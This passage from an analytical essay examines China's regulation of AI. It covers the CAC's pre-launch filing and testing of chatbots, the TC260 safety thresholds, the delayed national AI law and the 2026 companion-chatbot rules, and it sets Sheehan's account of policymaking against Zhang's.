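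Three senior people, including the company's legal representative, sign the assessment report. The fullest account of what happens next is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise read Chinese policy documents and legal analysis and interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

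The company first files its algorithm in the existing registry, which is largely a formality. If the product is open to the public, the company then makes a separate generative AI filing through the CAC's provincial office. It submits its self-assessment, user agreement, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials accounts so they can try the chatbot before launch. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Nobody has published what the officials ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that political and other content controls came first. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, and the sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just passed the documents to Beijing.

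### Checking Sheehan's numbers

In his 2024 history, Sheehan took his figures from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, published in October 2023. He wrote that each training dataset would have to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content, which is slightly wrong. The limit for an individual source was 5 percent. The 4 percent comes from the 96 percent pass rate required for a sample of all the training data taken together. His other figure, 90 percent for acceptable answers, is right.

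TC260 kept all of these thresholds in the February 2024 document but relaxed other parts of the draft, much as the CAC had relaxed its own. In the draft, TC260 wrote that a chatbot's answers "shall not contain erroneous content", but in the final document it asked for technical measures to reduce errors.

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), followed and took effect on November 1, 2025. Its main text includes the 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent pass rate for answers. The tests of the whole training collection and of refusals have the same numbers as before but now appear in an appendix of reference methods. This makes them look more like guidance, though a company that ignored them would be taking a risk if officials still used them.

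The companies helped write these tests. TC260 lists Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and several AI startups among the organizations that drafted the 2024 document, and DeepSeek joined the list for the national standard. Both documents list Zhang Linghan as a drafter. The lists also include state research institutes and a body under the police ministry, and they don't show who proposed which number. Even so, they are firmer evidence of outside participation than anything available for the Interim Measures, on which the companies lobbied in private.

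### Registration or licensing?

Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, came close to the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Bit Wise quotes, she cites lawyers who have observed that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a license to launch.

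Zhang has a good case on the legal form, because the Interim Measures call the procedure a filing and deal with administrative permits in a separate article. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it was not really possible to "fail", since a company could always change its model and try again. But that can take a long time, and presumably the company has no formal refusal to challenge.

For public chatbots, Sheehan's description is closer to actual practice. Bit Wise concluded that officials get access to these products before launch and can keep them offline. The interviews support Sheehan's account, but they are not wholly independent of it, because he commented on a draft of the article. The interviews also came from a period when the procedure kept changing, so Zhang's lawyers may have seen easier cases.

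Bit Wise found that the CAC had kept the old algorithm registry and added a second filing beside it. This corrects one point in Sheehan's account, which describes regulators as expanding the registry until it worked like a license. Lawyers call the result a "dual registration system", and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Cybersecurity 2026* that generative AI products still need both filings. One of Bit Wise's interviewees explained the gap between the regulation and the procedure by saying that practice had started first and formal lawmaking might follow.

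The April 2023 draft required every provider to submit a security assessment before launch. The final text dropped the words about timing, but the CAC then required companies to pass its tests before launch anyway, so companies and scholars may have won less than the change in wording suggests. The gate fits Sheehan's broader claim that officials below the top leadership do much of the policymaking, because the CAC seems to have built it through day-to-day administration. But there is no public record of who decided to set it up.

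### More approvals and faster decisions

The CAC had accepted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024, according to the CAC report that Cui (2025) summarized in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* for *China Daily*. It accepted 238 new services in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment study gives the same yearly figures but wrongly attributes them to the algorithm registry instead of the separate generative AI filings.

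The pace has since increased. Another 446 services completed the filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) reports a total of 796 by the end of February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC announced 72 more for March and April, which would bring the total to 868.

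These numbers do not give an approval rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the process. However, research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them to the public.

There are better signs that the process has become easier. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. Applications that only connect to an already approved model can now use a lighter registration with a local office, and 481 had done so by the end of February 2026. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, recalls that some companies at first waited several months for an answer, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial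 uses. He now calls enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable" and credits the years regulators have spent meeting companies and reviewing their test results. He is arguing that regulation need not hold back American AI companies, and he gives no figures for current waiting times.

Another possible reason for the easing, according to the Carnegie Endowment study, is that a chatbot answers one person at a time. A forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen therefore does less damage to the party's control than a social media post that millions of people share.

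By contrast, *China TMT* (2025), the law firm Bird & Bird's update on technology law for November and December, describes AI enforcement as "significantly intensified". Its examples include the CAC's announcement of 73 newly filed services, so the firm counts the growing number of approvals as part of tougher enforcement. According to Bit Wise, officials also stay in contact with companies after a launch, much as they do with ordinary online platforms. A company may therefore get its chatbot approved sooner and still face close supervision once people are using it.

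## Does the account hold up, and does it show whether the state or firms are in charge?

Sheehan has made two forecasts about Chinese AI rules that can now be checked. He was wrong about the timing of a national AI law, but he and Singer were right about a regulation on companion chatbots.

### The missing AI law

In his 2023 overview, Sheehan expected a draft national AI law in late 2023 or 2024. He had good reason to, because the State Council had announced that it would work towards one, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes, and Chinese scholars were already circulating their own draft. But the government has still not published a draft.

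The Carnegie Endowment study attributes the delay to the leadership's turn towards growth after ChatGPT. Officials instead chose to adjust the existing rules piece by piece. In 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

Official promises on AI legislation have become stronger in 2026. In March the head of the legislature's standing committee said only that it would step up research on the subject (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026)). By May the State Council's agenda included accelerating a comprehensive law (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)). An NDRC spokesman promised faster work on July 31 (the technology site IT Home (2026)), and another NDRC official made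 the same promise on November 3. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national AI law. On November 6 the legislature adopted laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it did not adopt an AI law (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

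The missed forecast barely weakens Sheehan's model. He described a government that prefers narrow rules it can issue quickly and then revise, and the government has kept issuing them. If anything, he underestimated how long officials would be content with that approach.

### Companion chatbots

On December 27, 2025, the CAC published draft rules on AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (February 2026), Singer and Sheehan considered the clause on training data the most burdensome for companies. It would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that person's conversations. Existing standards let companies use conversations by default as long as users could opt out, and almost all companies did so. Singer and Sheehan called the clause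 a "prime candidate" for being softened or removed.

The final rules, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on April 10, 2026, took effect on July 15. The table compares the CAC's draft (2025) with the final text, using the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

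| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only continuing emotional interaction; work assistants, customer service, education and similar tools are otherwise exempt |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| User who threatens suicide | A person takes over the chat and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and makes the same contact |
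| Minors | Companionship services allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under age 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings; no such ban |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed |

The CAC therefore softened the clause, as Singer and Sheehan had expected, but not as much as companies might have wanted. People tell companion chatbots about their health and other private matters, and all personal information about children under 14 counts as sensitive under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* points out. A company would have to separate this material from ordinary chat before using the rest. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese firm, warned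 clients that their opt-out systems might need to change.

Singer and Sheehan were also right that the CAC was unlikely to impose such strict rules on every chatbot. They reasoned that officials knew how much the data clause would hurt Chinese developers. The forecast was fairly safe, since the CAC had relaxed its generative AI draft in much the same way in 2023. But they named the clause in advance, which tests their account better than explaining a change afterwards would.

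It is not clear who persuaded the CAC to drop the human takeover requirement from the final text. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had argued that a stranger's sudden arrival in a private conversation could make a crisis worse. Companies also had an interest in dropping the requirement, because they would have had to keep staff ready to step in. But the revision did not simply follow companies' wishes, since it also made the rules for minors stricter and added new fines.

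The origins of the regulation fit Sheehan's account better. There had been no highly publicized suicide linked to a chatbot in China, but Chinese policy experts often cited the American lawsuit against Character.ai over a Florida teenager's death. A Chinese standards body then listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, three months before the draft. Experts who followed foreign debates seem to have brought the problem to officials' attention, much as Sheehan's model would suggest.

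### Robotaxis and jobs

Officials' growing concern about jobs began within China, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese government and company policy to rank seven risks from AI. The effect on jobs rose from sixth to second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", but he has seen the same shift in policy documents and state media.

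He traces much of it to Wuhan, where Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service in 2024. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the passages on robotaxis drew attention online. A couple of weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was jaywalking and was not seriously hurt, and the argument about jobs became a top trending topic.

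Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and canceling at the last minute. He could find no record of this "strike". It may have been a rumor or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed the evidence. He is more confident that the outcry changed official thinking, because several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told him so.

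Sheehan relies on the same sort of evidence here as for the delivery riders' clause, but the documents support this case less well. The riders' problem reached the State Council within a year. The first major policy document he cites after the Wuhan robotaxi dispute is the government's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, which called for assessments of employment risk in the second half of 2025. By then young people had been struggling to find work for years. The dispute may have given officials a vivid example of a problem they would have had to address anyway because of the weak job market.

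The policy response has been modest so far. A voluntary national standard now gives companies guidance on assessing job losses. The labor ministry promised in January 2026 to issue documents on AI and employment, but Sheehan had seen nothing concrete two months later. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company could not lawfully fire someone just because AI could do the job. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow the transition and buy time.

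Sheehan also heard an account that would give a top leader a larger part. In it, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the NDRC until 2023, became personally worried about AI and jobs and commissioned a study. Sheehan places this "firmly in the realm of rumor".

### Does policy follow the leaders' mood?

The 2025 Carnegie study offers a more top-down explanation than the earlier series. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen controls to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten them when they feel strong. The economy affects policy in the same way, because leaders can more easily tolerate the damage from a crackdown when growth is high. The study divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

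| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy and investment | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5%; China's share of world funding for AI startups rises from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | CAC's first two AI regulations; $2.8 billion antitrust fine for Alibaba |
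| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; NDRC gains influence |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek | Venture funding for AI startups falls by almost half in early 2025 | Unsettled |

According to the study, leaders' confidence in Chinese AI and the economy moved together until 2025, when they diverged for the first time. That fits the second and third periods well, but the first less well, since the economy was growing steadily while leaders thought Chinese AI still had to catch up. Policy was permissive then, so confidence seems to explain more than growth does. The boundaries between periods are also rough, as the CAC's stopgap rules of late 2019 came before the "Crackdown" began.

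A pattern is easy to find in only four periods, but hard to test. The latest period could have tested it, but the study makes no firm prediction about that period. Since then the CAC has tightened some controls, such as mandatory labels on AI-generated content, while approving chatbots faster and softening the companion rules. Singer and Sheehan could reasonably say that they would expect this mixture when the two pressures conflict, but it is hard to name a policy that would have proved them wrong.

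The cycle is consistent with the policy funnel. It adds detail to the layer that Sheehan calls Xi Jinping and party ideology by suggesting when leaders will want more control and when they will accept less. It cannot explain why a regulation has a clause on delivery riders or uses Tencent's term for deepfakes, so Sheehan's histories remain more useful for explaining those details.

His account of the NDRC is harder to reconcile with the original emphasis on mid-level officials. He now reports that top leaders made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy, probably in the second half of 2023, because they did not want to leave the subject mainly to a content regulator. He does not know whether the NDRC coordinates policy itself or one of its leaders chairs a small committee of agencies, but he guesses there is a committee. He asks readers to treat what he has heard about this bureaucratic competition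 with caution.

If Sheehan is right, the leadership changed who had a say over AI regulation and what they were supposed to achieve. The NDRC was the second signatory on the companion rules, as it had been on the Interim Measures. Outsiders would also deserve less credit for softening the Interim Measures. In his 2026 article, Sheehan says that leaders' priorities shifted from control to catching up and the CAC "quickly got the memo". If so, the scholars and lobbyists mostly helped the CAC choose which clauses to change.

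### Zhang's rival account

Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California puts more weight on hierarchy. In her book *High Wire* (2024), on China's regulation of its big technology companies, she describes regulators who are lenient for long periods, then suddenly crack down when the top leadership signals a change.

She applies similar ideas to newer technologies in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments. The plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", which Zhang explains as letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly when concrete risks emerge. In practice, she says, the state often puts off sweeping action until a problem is highly visible and politically important. She thinks this approach helped China's internet companies grow and that the government has taken a similar stance on generative AI. But sharp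 swings in regulation frighten investors.

The plan also calls for "sandbox regulation", in which the state has to act before companies can. Driverless cars could not leave the laboratory until officials opened testing zones, approved pilot programs and worked out liability rules. Zhang says robotaxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while the United States has allowed commercial services in only six. She credits China's hierarchy, which can coordinate laws, permits and local experiments quickly once leaders decide an industry is strategic.

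Zhang's account fits the crackdown on Alibaba and the long official neglect of delivery riders, but it fits the chatbot rules less well. The CAC published its generative AI draft before Chinese chatbots were widely available, and it drafted the companion rules before China had a prominent case of the harm they were meant to prevent. Consultation then made both sets of rules milder. Sheehan describes that process better, though Zhang's emphasis on leaders' signals may explain why the CAC was willing to compromise in 2023.

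Wuhan shows how the two accounts can both be right. The state removed obstacles to robotaxis, as Zhang would expect, and drivers' complaints then put jobs on the policy agenda, as Sheehan would expect.

### Who drives development?

Who drives the development of Chinese AI is a separate question from who writes the rules. Sheehan's histories contain little about the former because they leave out industrial policy. He addressed it more directly in June 2026, in the essay for American readers in which he praised the CAC's more streamlined enforcement.

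In that essay, Sheehan points out that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. He does not think the rules caused this, and says the effect of policy "pales in comparison" with that of access to capital, research talent and computing power. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and resources to build on a large scale. American companies have more capital and computing power, which he thinks has helped them regain some of their lead over the past year.

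This is a good argument against the claim that regulation must hold a country back, but a weaker one for the claim that government matters little, because governments affect all three things on Sheehan's list. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Chinese officials created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to research the Carnegie study cites, and placed many of them in inland regions that private investors had avoided. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina collection that major state banks have more recently aimed for growth of around 30 percent in loans to innovative companies.

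DeepSeek is the best-known case of a company getting ahead of the state. It was a small, little-known startup connected to a hedge fund, and its success in early 2025 seems to have surprised China's leaders. In May 2024, it had set off a price war by charging very little for one of its models. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. The companies did this to compete for customers, and no regulation required it.

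But once DeepSeek was famous, officials took a close interest in it. The Carnegie study cites press reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet its managers and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. These controls limit who can fund the company and where its staff can go, but not what it builds.

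The state may soon have more control over what companies can sell abroad. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app, and it would exempt technology that is already public. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

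"The state" is also many governments with their own interests. The Carnegie study, published in July 2025, called AI+ a "policy meme", a slogan that signaled what leaders wanted without assigning tasks to ministries. The government has since issued a formal plan, but provinces had already begun acting on the slogan. Liaoning, for example, set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Local officials wanted to attract investment and show their superiors they were competent, and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models for similar reasons.

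This enthusiasm can be wasteful. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centers to meet targets, often with little regard for demand or whether the local grid could power them. In the new five-year plan, Beijing tries to bring this construction back under central control. But it also promises leading companies "greater autonomy" in choosing technical approaches and partners on state-funded projects, according to Ben Murphy of Georgetown University.
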